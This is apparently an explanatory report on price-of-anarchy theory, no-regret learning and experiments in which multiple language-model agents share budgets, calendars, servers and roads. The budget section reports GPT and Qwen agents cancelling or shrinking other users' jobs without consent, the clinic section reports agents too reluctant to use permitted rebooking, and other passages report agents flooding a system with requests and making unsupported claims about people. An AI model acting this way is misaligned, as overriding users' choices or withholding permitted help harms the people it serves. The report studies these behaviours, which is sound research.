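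Now an engineer adds a converter that takes no time and lets agents send results from the shared search to the shared analysis. An agent in pipeline 1 can cut its wait from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 + 0.501 = 1.001 seconds, so it switches. Others follow, because a shared service never takes longer than the dedicated one it replaces. In the end all thousand agents use both shared services, and each waits 1 + 1 = 2 seconds. An agent that switches back alone still waits 2 seconds, 1 at a shared service and 1 at a dedicated one.

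The converter has made everyone's wait a third longer, which is the largest increase possible with linear delays and small users. A new option can't make the best possible plan worse, and total delay in the new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the delay under that plan, so it is at most 4/3 of the delay in the old equilibrium. Removing the converter would restore the 1.5-second wait, but in a large system it may be hard to know what to remove. Roughgarden and Tardos cite a proof that detecting the paradox in a given network is computationally difficult.

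### Agents that learn

The proofs so far assume that agents reach an equilibrium, but agents that learn from experience may never do so. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) collects theorems that rule out any general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when each agent adjusts without regard to the others' payoffs. Learning can guarantee a weaker property, the absence of regret.

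An agent's regret is its average cost so far minus the average cost it would have had by always taking the single action that is best in hindsight. Under no-regret learning, any positive regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. Simple algorithms achieve this, some even when the agent learns very little after each round.

The two agents that switch back and forth between servers at the same time have regret. Each waits 2 seconds in every round but would have waited only 1.5 on average by staying on one server, so no-regret learners couldn't keep switching like this.

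They can, however, keep behaving in ways that aren't a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden gives an example with four agents and six servers, where each server's delay in seconds equals the number of agents on it. At a pure equilibrium, the agents all use different servers and each waits 1 second. Suppose instead that in each round they use either the three even-numbered servers or the three odd-numbered ones, with two agents sharing one of the three, and that they rotate evenly through all such arrangements. Each agent then waits 1.5 seconds on average. It would also have averaged 1.5 seconds on any fixed server, so it has no regret, even though two agents share a server in every round while three servers are empty.

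The frequencies of these arrangements form a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The long-run play of no-regret learners approaches the set of such distributions.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, proved that the limit of 5/2 for linear delays still holds for no-regret learners, even if their play never settles. Roughgarden then showed that the same is true of every limit that comes from a smoothness proof. The proof uses the equilibrium only in step 2, to compare what each agent does with its part in the optimum. That part is a single fixed action, and a no-regret learner does about as well on average as with any fixed action. Step 3 holds for every outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium. So the same steps, averaged over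 many rounds, give

average C ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·(average C) + total regret,

and therefore

average C ≤ [λ·C(s*) + total regret] / (1 − μ).

In the three-agent game, the lowest possible total delay is 6 seconds. If the agents' regrets add up to 0.4 seconds, their average total delay is at most 15.6 seconds, compared with 15 seconds in the worst equilibrium. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the average is over the joint distribution and the regret term is zero.

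This matters for AI agents because the guarantee depends on their regret, not on how they learn or whether anyone could compute an equilibrium. An operator could estimate that regret from logs by working out how long each agent would have waited with each fixed choice. *Learning in Games* (2016) shows that in smooth games, a broad class of learning rules reaches good welfare quickly. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that in routing with very many small users, no-regret play comes close to an equilibrium.

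Limits can also be proved when agents make some mistakes. If no agent could reduce its delay to less than 1/(1 + ε) of its current level by switching alone, Roughgarden's formula for linear delays gives a limit of (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 2.9 for ε = 0.1 and 5 for ε = 0.5. The formula gives no limit at ε = 2.

Agents that always choose whatever looks best at the moment may not have low regret. Blum and colleagues compare them with no-regret agents in games where players choose what to cover, such as internet providers choosing cities, and each addition is worth less the more the others already cover. No-regret players get at least half of the best possible welfare, while players that keep making the best immediate response can end up with about 1/n of it, where n is the number of players.

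For congestion games as a class, the smoothness limit is no looser than the best limit for pure equilibria alone, even though it covers much more behaviour. Roughgarden proved that, whatever set of delay curves a designer allows, some games with those curves have pure equilibria whose efficiency loss reaches this limit or comes as close to it as one likes.

### What the limits assume

The standard analysis assumes that every player knows everyone's payoffs. No-regret learners need feedback only about their own costs, but the game must stay much the same from round to round. If the workload changes every hour, even the best fixed action may be poor, so an agent with no regret may still do badly. Roughgarden describes extensions to players with private information, which matter most for auctions. In most of the games studied, these extensions require each player's information to be independent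 of the others'. That assumption is doubtful for agents that run on the same model and read the same sources.

The set of players is also fixed. The limit of 5/2 holds for any number of agents, but it compares their total delay with that of the best plan for the same number, so the ratio doesn't measure the harm agents can do by copying themselves. Suppose ten agents share one server whose delay equals the number of users, and each launches a copy of itself. The total delay rises from 100 to 400, but the price of anarchy is 1 both times because there is no other server to send anyone to.

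The limits for congestion games also no longer hold when some agents behave arbitrarily, since a broken agent that floods a service delays everyone else using it. For the covering games, by contrast, Blum and colleagues show that the no-regret players and any number of erratic ones together still produce at least half of what the no-regret players could have achieved alone.

Finally, step 1 of the proof requires welfare to be the sum of the players' own payoffs. This fails with tolls, because an agent's cost then includes a payment that isn't part of the total delay. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) shows that ordinary smoothness limits can be too loose in such cases, and develops a generalised version that gives exact limits.

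A designer may also care about something other than a sum, such as the load on the busiest server. Suppose 100 agents share 100 servers, and each server's delay in seconds is again equal to its number of users. In each round, ten agents crowd onto one server and the other 90 each have a server to themselves, with the roles rotating evenly. The average wait is 1.9 seconds, and an agent that stuck to one server would have averaged 1.99, so no agent has any regret. The total delay is 1.9 times the optimum, within the limit of 5/2, but the busiest server carries ten times the load it would at the optimum. Blum and colleagues proved that with n identical servers this loss can grow at least as fast as the square root of n under no-regret play, while at Nash equilibria it grows more slowly than the logarithm of n.

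## Whether AI agents reach the equilibria that the theory assumes

A bound on the price of anarchy covers every equilibrium of a game, including those that agents would almost never reach. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the best-known bounds depend on these unlikely equilibria, and that agents can have low regret while their behavior never settles.

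### Bad equilibria that learning moves away from

In the three-agent game that reaches the limit of 5/2, each agent waits 5 seconds if all three use their long plans and 2 seconds if all three use their short plans. Both outcomes are equilibria. If agents B and C use their short plans with probabilities b and c, agent A waits an average of 5 + b seconds with its long plan and 5 − b − 2c seconds with its short one. The short plan is therefore faster for A unless B and C never use theirs. If B and C each try their short plans 10% of the time, A waits 5.1 seconds with its long plan and 4.7 with its short one, so it shifts towards the short plan, which gives B and C more reason to do the same.

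Piliouras and colleagues prove that learning never approaches the long-plan equilibrium if every agent starts with some chance of using either plan and the learning steadily lowers Rosenthal's potential. The potential is 12 when all agents use their long plans, the highest of any outcome, and 6 when all use their short plans. Breaking the tie makes the long-plan equilibrium only slightly more stable. If the U services are 1% slower, A strictly prefers its long plan when the others use theirs, but this preference lasts only while b + c is below about 0.005.

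The limit of 5/2 is still correct, but it is a poor prediction for this game because agents that experiment will probably lose nothing in the long run. Agents that start on the long plans and never try anything else would stay on them, as might happen with a fixed default. In a similar four-agent game, simulated learning became very slow near the bad equilibrium before moving away, so agents with a short task could spend most of the task near that equilibrium.

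### Weighting equilibria by how often agents reach them

Learning agents do converge to some other bad equilibria. Suppose two agents exchange files and each chooses a new format or an old one. Each gets 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. Either matching choice is an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1/2 and the price of stability is 1. An agent that expects the other to choose the old format more than two-thirds of the time does best to choose it too.

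*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) proposes an average price of anarchy for such games. It uses replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning in which an agent increases its use of a strategy faster the further that strategy's payoff exceeds the agent's average. The average weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. With the incentives in the file example, 73.64% of starting points lead to the better equilibrium and 26.36% to the worse one, so average welfare is 0.7364 · 1 + 0.2636 · ½, or about 87% of the optimum. If the new format is worth w instead of 2, the worst equilibrium yields only 1/w of the optimum, but the average never falls below about 83%.

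These weights assume that every starting point is equally likely, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they may well begin with the same preference. An operator could instead estimate the starting points from its agents' behavior in the first few rounds.

The average also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Piliouras and colleagues use a version of the game in which each agent's cost is 1 at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse one, so the average ratio is 1.26. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost leaves the incentives and the learning unchanged, but the two costs become 0.01 and 1.01, and the average ratio rises to about 27.

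They find a related weakness in the limit of 5/2, which requires delays of the form ax + b, where x is the number of agents and neither a nor b is negative. Suppose a server takes 1 millisecond when one agent uses it and 100 milliseconds for each agent when two do, perhaps because the second job displaces cached data. The line through these points is 99x − 98, so b is negative even though every actual delay is positive. Curves that engineers fit to real delays can easily have this form. If two agents choose between two such servers by flipping coins, they wait 50.5 milliseconds on average, although each would wait only 1 if they used different servers. Here too, learning moves away from the bad equilibrium. Once one agent becomes more likely to choose one server, the second agent does better on the other, so they end up on different servers and the average price of anarchy is 1.

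### Low regret without stability

Price-of-anarchy bounds from smoothness proofs also apply to no-regret learners, whether or not they reach an equilibrium. Agents with no regret can still behave strangely, however. Suppose two agents alternate between two servers without ever colliding, and each server's delay in seconds equals its number of users. Each agent also runs a pointless 0.4-second check in every round, so it waits 1.4 seconds. If one agent instead always used the same server and skipped the check, it would collide with the other half the time and wait 1.5 seconds on average. Neither agent therefore has any regret, although each could save 0.4 seconds per round by continuing to alternate and dropping the check.

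The total delay is 1.4 times the optimum, well within the limit. Piliouras and colleagues get this behavior from contrived algorithms, which follow a script and switch to an ordinary learning rule if anything departs from it. The example proves that low regret doesn't guarantee sensible play, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary learners to behave like these algorithms.

A stricter measure, swap regret, measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. This would detect the pointless check. But Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents and two actions each in which average swap regret shrinks to zero and each agent's average behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium, while actual play is chaotic. The chaos requires three of the agents to start exactly like the other three. When the starting points differed by about 0.00001, the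 simulated agents drifted apart and ended up in different cycles, depending on those differences.

In their most practical example, a large number of small agents choose between two identical servers, each with a delay of xᵖ when it has a share x of the traffic. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. The agents use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that shifts probability towards whichever option has just done better. If they shift too much at each step, they overshoot the even split. Most of them move to the faster server, slow it down, then move back, and they never settle.

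If the shares alternate between 10% and 90%, total delay is 1.64 times the optimum for p = 1 and 5.2 times for p = 3. As the steps grow, the ratio approaches 2ᵖ, which is 2 for p = 1 and 8 for p = 3. The worst equilibria in any network with delays of these degrees have ratios of 1.33 and 1.90, respectively. Smaller steps would prevent overshooting, but the safe size depends on the number of agents and how steeply delays rise, which an individual agent may not know. With two unequal servers, a similar rule can send 10% of the traffic to one of them, then 70%, then 90%, then 10% again. A rule of this kind that has a three-step cycle also has paths that never settle into a cycle.

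This doesn't contradict the theorem about no-regret learners, because agents that keep overshooting have high regret. With p = 1 and shares of 10% and 90%, the average delay is 0.82, but an agent that stayed on either server would have averaged 0.5. Someone who measured regret would notice the problem, but it wouldn't show up in the average loads, because each server carries half the traffic over time.

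Theorists also use sink equilibria to analyze play that never settles. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that agents can't leave by making best responses one at a time, though they can get from any outcome in the set to any other. Suppose a monitoring agent and a crawler each choose one of two servers. The monitoring agent gets 2 if they are on the same server and nothing otherwise, while the crawler gets 3 if they are on different servers and nothing otherwise. One of them always wants to move, so play cycles through all four combinations forever. The two agents' combined welfare is 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5 out of a possible 3.

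Rosenthal's argument shows that such moves end at an ordinary equilibrium in congestion games, so sink equilibria matter mainly in other games. In the covering games described earlier, for example, agents that keep making best responses can do far worse than at any Nash equilibrium. But Panageas and Piliouras cite games in which cycling gives better outcomes than the best equilibrium.

### What language models did in experiments

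A language model usually adapts during a task by reading about earlier rounds in its prompt, not by following a known formula, so only experiments can show how much regret it has. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on repeated decisions and repeated games. After each round, the models learned how every option would have done. In most cases their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret shrank, but in some simple cases GPT-4's did not. Park and colleagues also devised a training objective that penalises regret directly, which helped in those cases. They did not conclude that language models are no-regret learners.

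Later work found that regret depends heavily on how the prompt describes the past. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds. Game A has two routes, and each costs 210 points plus 10 for every agent that uses it. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route and pay 300. Game B adds a free bridge that lets agents combine the congested halves of the two routes. An agent always saves at least 30 points by taking the bridge, but if all 18 take it, each pays 360, which is another case of Braess's paradox. The total cost is then 6,480. The lowest possible total is 5,360, with only a few agents on the bridge, so the price of anarchy is 6,480/5,360, or about 1.21.

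Goodyear and colleagues tried eight ways of describing the game's history to the agents. Agents saw a full transcript or a summary, everyone's choices or only their own, and either their payoffs or how much higher their payoff would have been on the best route. The table shows some of the results for Game B, with two learning algorithms and an earlier experiment on people for comparison.

| Players | Average number on the bridge, out of 18 |
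| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: transcript, everyone's choices, payoffs | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o: summary, everyone's choices, payoffs | 10.88 |
| GPT-4o: transcript, own choices, regret | 17.52 |
| GPT-4o: summary, own choices, regret | 17.71 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.87 |
| EXP3, which sees only its own payoffs | 13.81 |
| People | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

About three-quarters of the time, agents given the first description took a route that was certain to leave them worse off. Including regret in the same model's prompt brought play close to the equilibrium only if the prompt also summarised the history or left out the other agents' choices. When the prompt contained a full transcript with everyone's choices and the agent's regret, only 9.9 agents took the bridge on average. An agent in ordinary use rarely learns how the options it rejected would have turned out, so the rows with payoffs are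 probably closer to practice.

In Game A, the number of agents per route averaged close to nine over all rounds with almost every description, as the theory predicts. Within single rounds, however, agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto one route, leaving only about 15% on the other, compared with about 40% for agents with summaries. A round with 15 agents on one route and three on the other costs 13% more than an even split. Summaries also made regret four to five times lower. In Game B, summaries generally lowered payoffs because they brought the agents closer to an equilibrium that is bad for all of them.

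Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied a game in which agents benefit when others join. Each of 50 GPT-5 agents had a private value for joining, from 0 to 49. An agent that joined got this value plus β for every other participant, minus a price. Each agent had to forecast the number of participants before deciding whether to join. At the predicted equilibrium, all agents forecast the same number, and that many join.

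When agents saw no history, their typical forecast error was 6.7 participants with β at 0.25 and 14.0 with β at 0.75. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. The next table shows the errors when agents saw only the last round and when they saw the longest history.

| Prices over time | β = 0.25: last round → longest history | β = 0.75: last round → longest history |
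| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 6.2 → 2.2 | 11.1 → 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 → 2.5 | 17.2 → 5.0 |
| Swinging less and less | 15.9 → 6.5 | 18.7 → 13.9 |
| Swinging more and more | 17.2 → 4.3 | 18.7 → 9.1 |

More history helped in every case, but seeing only the last round was often worse than seeing no history. When prices swung less and less and β was 0.75, even the longest history was barely better than none.

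Not all of these forecast errors lead to bad decisions. With β = 0.75, an error of 14 participants changes an agent's expected payoff by 10.5, which can reverse the decision of an agent whose value is within 10.5 of the cutoff. With β = 0.25, an error of 6.7 participants changes the payoff by only about 1.7, so few agents would choose differently.

Newer models have replaced all of these and may play better. The effect of the prompt is a reason to test the whole agent, including its memory, and not just the model.

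### Measuring regret from logs

A bound from a smoothness proof holds for any play that meets the proof's conditions, so an operator can check those conditions instead of looking for an equilibrium. In a congestion game, the operator would estimate how delay rises with load, check that the fitted curve has the form the proof requires, and measure each agent's regret.

Suppose an agent shares two servers with four others, and each server's delay in seconds equals its number of users. The operator needs a log of every agent's choice in each round to work out how long this agent would have waited on each server if the others' choices had stayed the same.

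| Round | Others on servers 1 and 2 | Agent's choice | Actual wait | Wait on server 1 | Wait on server 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | Server 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | Server 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | Server 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | Server 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Server 2 was the best fixed choice, so the agent's average regret is 3.75 − 2.75 = 1 second. In general, with cost Cᵢ, choices sᵗ in round t and T rounds in all, agent i's average regret is

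(1/T) · [Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − minₐ Σₜ Cᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ)],

where a is a fixed action and sᵗ₋ᵢ is what the others did. The others might have reacted if the agent had behaved differently, but the proof uses exactly this comparison, so the operator doesn't have to predict their reactions.

Goodyear and colleagues instead compare each choice with the best route in that round. The agent in the table could have averaged 2.25 seconds by always taking the best route, so its regret is 1.5 seconds. Regret measured this way is never lower than standard regret, so a low value means that standard regret is also low, but a high value may not indicate a problem. For example, two agents that each choose between two servers by flipping a coin have an average regret of half a second by this measure and zero by the standard one.

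If regret levels off above zero, the limit still holds but is looser. A few rounds are not enough to measure regret reliably, because some fixed action will often look good in hindsight by luck. If the workload changes during the day, the operator should also calculate regret separately for each period.

Missing information is often the hardest problem. Many logs record how long an agent waited but not how busy the other servers were. The operator then has to collect load data from the servers themselves or occasionally send requests at random to servers that the agents avoid.

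## Losses when agents for different users share a resource

The experiments described so far used games in which every choice has a known payoff. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave agents the kinds of tasks people already delegate, such as booking a clinic appointment or ordering a team dinner, and measured what users lose when each has a separate agent.

The study compared a coordinator, which serves all the users at once, with two kinds of team in which each user has their own agent. Agents can message one another in a communicating team but not in a silent one. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, and in most cases ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table shows the averages for two Claude models.

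| Shared resource | Scenarios | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator, communicating team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, communicating team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight compute budget | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 3 | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
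| Clinic calendar | 24 | Share of urgent patients who get a timely booking, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |
| Group orders and bookings | 25 | Share of runs that honour one user's particular request | 88%, 44% | 75%, 37% |

The coordinator did better in every row. Paliskara and colleagues turned the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue into a benchmark called MAMUBench.

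### A budget that nobody divides

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that start automatically in the evening and are due at nine the next morning. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units in which models produce text), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 test runs need 72 million and are for a launch review on Monday. Viktor's ten experiments need 54 million, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 routine checks need 72 million, and he is happy to drop some. Rosa's build needs 90 million and can wait until Friday.

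The agents never see numerical values for the jobs, but the users' messages make the priorities fairly clear. All of Nadia's runs and five of Viktor's would take 99 million tokens, leaving nothing for Omar or Rosa.

Letting every job run as planned is close to the worst option. At their planned speed, the jobs take 15 hours and together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget would run out after a little over five hours, with most jobs about a third done. Unfinished jobs score nothing, so someone has to stop some jobs early, including jobs that somebody wants. Silent teams reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

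Letting agents message each other helped, but large teams still stalled. In communicating teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to change a job at some point. In teams of sixteen, those shares fell to 10% and 25%. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent tried to change a job in the final third of the night. In a regression, Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

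The system let any agent cancel anyone's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cuts low-value jobs without asking may help the group, though the users whose jobs it cancels are unlikely to see it that way.

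Because the researchers had chosen the jobs' values themselves, they rescored the same runs with a thousand random sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority. The comparison between the coordinator and the communicating team hardly changed. With the original values, the coordinator did better in all 22 usable scenarios for Opus 5 and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios for each of the other four models.

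### Why 30% of the optimum is not a price of anarchy

Opus 5's budget teams achieved 0.30 of the optimal value. This ratio may not be a price of anarchy, because the price of anarchy uses the value of the worst equilibrium, and nobody showed that these agents were at an equilibrium.

In the four-user example, a night on which nobody acts is not an equilibrium if each agent wants its own user's jobs done. Nadia's agent could gain by changing its own behaviour alone, adding workers to a few of its runs at a time so that many of them finished before the budget ran out. The true price of anarchy of these scenarios could be higher or lower than 0.30.

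The coordinator also falls well short of the optimum. Opus 5's coordinator missed 36 points of the available value, and its teams missed 70. The coordinator makes all the decisions itself, so conflict between players can't explain its 36 points. Giving each user a separate agent accounts for at most the other 34. Sonnet 5's coordinator missed 68 points and its teams missed only 20 more, so most of that model's loss doesn't come from having several agents.

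The same teams would look worse if they were compared with a better coordinator. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing systems are built around one dominant user, and reports unstable priorities and privacy violations when one agent serves several. The choice of scenarios also affects the comparison. In the clinic, the researchers selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, so that failures would reflect coordination rather than task difficulty, but this also favours the coordinator.

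The score for group orders doesn't measure social welfare. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has celiac disease, has left a note asking the group not to buy him the expensive certified gluten-free meal, because two plain side dishes will do. The score records whether the final order follows his note, not whether the other three enjoyed their dinner.

A price of anarchy is easier to test when the experimenter sets the payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a game in which agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Selfish play in this game provably achieves at least 3/4 of the best possible total value to the bidders, so an experimenter can check whether agents end up near the selfish outcome or the optimum.

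### Using repairs to separate the causes

If well-aligned agents lose value only because their users' interests conflict, clearer instructions about how to do the job shouldn't help much. In the server game, for example, each agent already does the best it can for its user. So if a fix recovers most of the loss while each agent still serves its own user, that is evidence that the loss was not strategic.

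The clinic provides the best evidence of this kind. Between 17 and 52 agents each handle one caller, and the calendar is full, so an agent with an urgent patient has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who held it. The clinic's written procedure allows this, but the agents failed because they were too reluctant to do it. Opus 5's agents tended to leave routine appointments in place, whereas a selfish agent would have taken a slot immediately. When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, 75% of Opus 5's urgent patients who missed their deadline had a booking for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waitlist place, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department.

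Paliskara and colleagues then added three instructions for agents to check the day's routine appointments before offering an urgent patient anything else, act on information from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Coordinators had reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5.

The coordinators didn't receive the new instructions, so this doesn't prove that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator. But the instructions cut Opus 5's loss to less than 5 points without changing the agents' users or powers, so most of the loss in the clinic was not strategic. Opus 5's results under three sets of instructions were within two points of one another. All three sets included the rule about checking routine appointments, which may account for most of the gain.

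Scattered information caused some of the other losses. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts that make a patient urgent arrive over several calls, sometimes from a relative who speaks to a different agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded 92.8% of the time when the facts came together and 56.9% when they didn't, while its coordinator's success rate fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%. Information was less of a problem for Opus 5. For 80% of the scattered-fact patients its teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Sending more messages didn't solve the problem either, since silent Opus 5 teams did better than communicating ones (81.0% against 69.5% in the same runs), though silent agents could still read the shared patient notes and calendar.

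The budget needed a different fix, so Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some tests only the lead could change jobs, and in others it advised the agents, which could still change jobs themselves. Teams with a lead outperformed leaderless teams in every version and at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Teams whose lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value also outperformed the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users.

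Since an adviser was enough, the agents' problem was probably more a failure to divide the budget than a fight over it. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of leadership. Every lead's brief said to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's said only "Do your best for everyone". The users also told their agents to accept the lead's decisions, and an agent that does so no longer acts purely for its own user. In most of the lead tests, the researchers also had to discard more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs because of provider errors.

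The merge queue separates leadership from knowledge more clearly. In its hardest scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes on a single test machine, but only 105 minutes remain before the release, so the best plan is to drop the least important change.

| Hardest merge-queue scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Communicating team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
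| Team that knows the order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and that the last change must drop out, no lead | 83% | 95% |

A lead agent without guidance made results worse, while a shared order of priority helped both models. The last two rows are based on only four or five runs per model. Across all three scenarios, teams without a coordinator merged 19% to 49% of pairs of changes in order of value, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinators. Part of this gain depends on cooperation, because the agent with the last change has to give up its user's goal for the night.

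In the group orders, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the relevant request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in view and 19% to 36% when it wasn't. A platform rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, while repeating those runs without the rule fixed 45.5%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out did no better than repeating the runs.

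Written house rules against checking out early or changing other people's items raised Opus 5's success from 44% to 58%, still far below its coordinator's 88%. In 73% of those runs, an agent still made a change that violated the request. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the original team runs, according to a Claude model that judged the transcripts. Paliskara and colleagues don't say that these claims caused the failures.

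Other tests also found large losses without a conflict between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that need the same resources at the same time and can deadlock, so that none of them makes progress. With a single round of messages, the deadlock rate was 86.7%, which was not a clear improvement, but prompts that fixed an order for taking resources reduced it to zero. By default, the agents waited, much like the large teams that let the budget run out.

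### When similar agents make the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing when given the same instructions, whereas people often do different things. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Their similarity could have helped them, since players who always make the same choice do best if they all cooperate.

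In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This looks like the server game, in which flooding is each agent's best choice, so self-interest could explain the behavior as well as similarity could. This is also a single run, and Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood, so the ratio of requests to accepted jobs doesn't measure lost welfare.

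A traffic experiment separates the two explanations. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on the same small GPT-5.4 model chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A road with n agents takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. An even split is an equilibrium in which each agent travels for 60 minutes. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to flip a fair coin, and the average is then 60.8 minutes. Self-interest alone therefore adds almost no travel time in this game, but the agents often did far worse.

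| What agents learned each day, besides their own recent trips | Average travel time |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no shared information, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. An average of 95 minutes is 1.58 times the optimum, which is above the theoretical maximum of 4/3 for an equilibrium with very many small users and linear delays.

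This outcome was not an equilibrium, so it doesn't contradict the theory. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road travelled for 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 minutes by being the only one to switch. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. Each agent on the crowded road had a regret of about 69 minutes a day, which an operator could have seen in the logs.

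The effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became less likely to take the recommended road after the warning, but they didn't lock onto the other one. Neither did the GPT model with reasoning turned on.

Travel times can fall when agents have different information. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all the agents saw yesterday's travel times, 65 when five of them received the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all of them did. Groups of 20 people given the same warning split almost evenly between the roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If those agents had been driving for users, the users would have borne most of the delay.

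A more capable model may not help much if many competitors use it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, study the minority game, in which each agent picks one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Suppose that weaker agents pick a certain side with probability ½ + ε, and that stronger agents detect this and pick the opposite side with probability q. If stronger agents make up a share f of a large population, the weaker agents' favourite side is the crowded one as long as

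2ε(1 − f) > (2q − 1)f.

The first term is the weaker agents' pull towards that side, and the second is the stronger agents' pull away from it. The two are equal at

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.25. Once more than a quarter of the agents are strong, they crowd the side they all expected to be empty and do worse than the weak ones. They could avoid this by sometimes flipping a coin instead, but they have to do so more often as their share grows. When half the agents are strong, each has to flip a coin more than two-thirds of the time, which leaves it only a small advantage.

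In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small, noisy advantage over ten agents on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With six Pro agents, the advantage reversed. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to help it act differently from the others, but the agents seldom followed it and the advantage didn't return. A control in which the strong agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal. The pilot is therefore better evidence that similar agents make similar choices than that they judge the crowd's behavior well.

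Chong and colleagues also cite a test in which 16 models each played against a copy of themselves in games that rewarded the players for choosing differently. The copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language-model agents competing for limited capacity coordinate no better than people or simple rules. An operator may therefore gain more from making its agents differ, for example by assigning them to servers at random, than from upgrading the model they all use.

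### When the goals are incompatible

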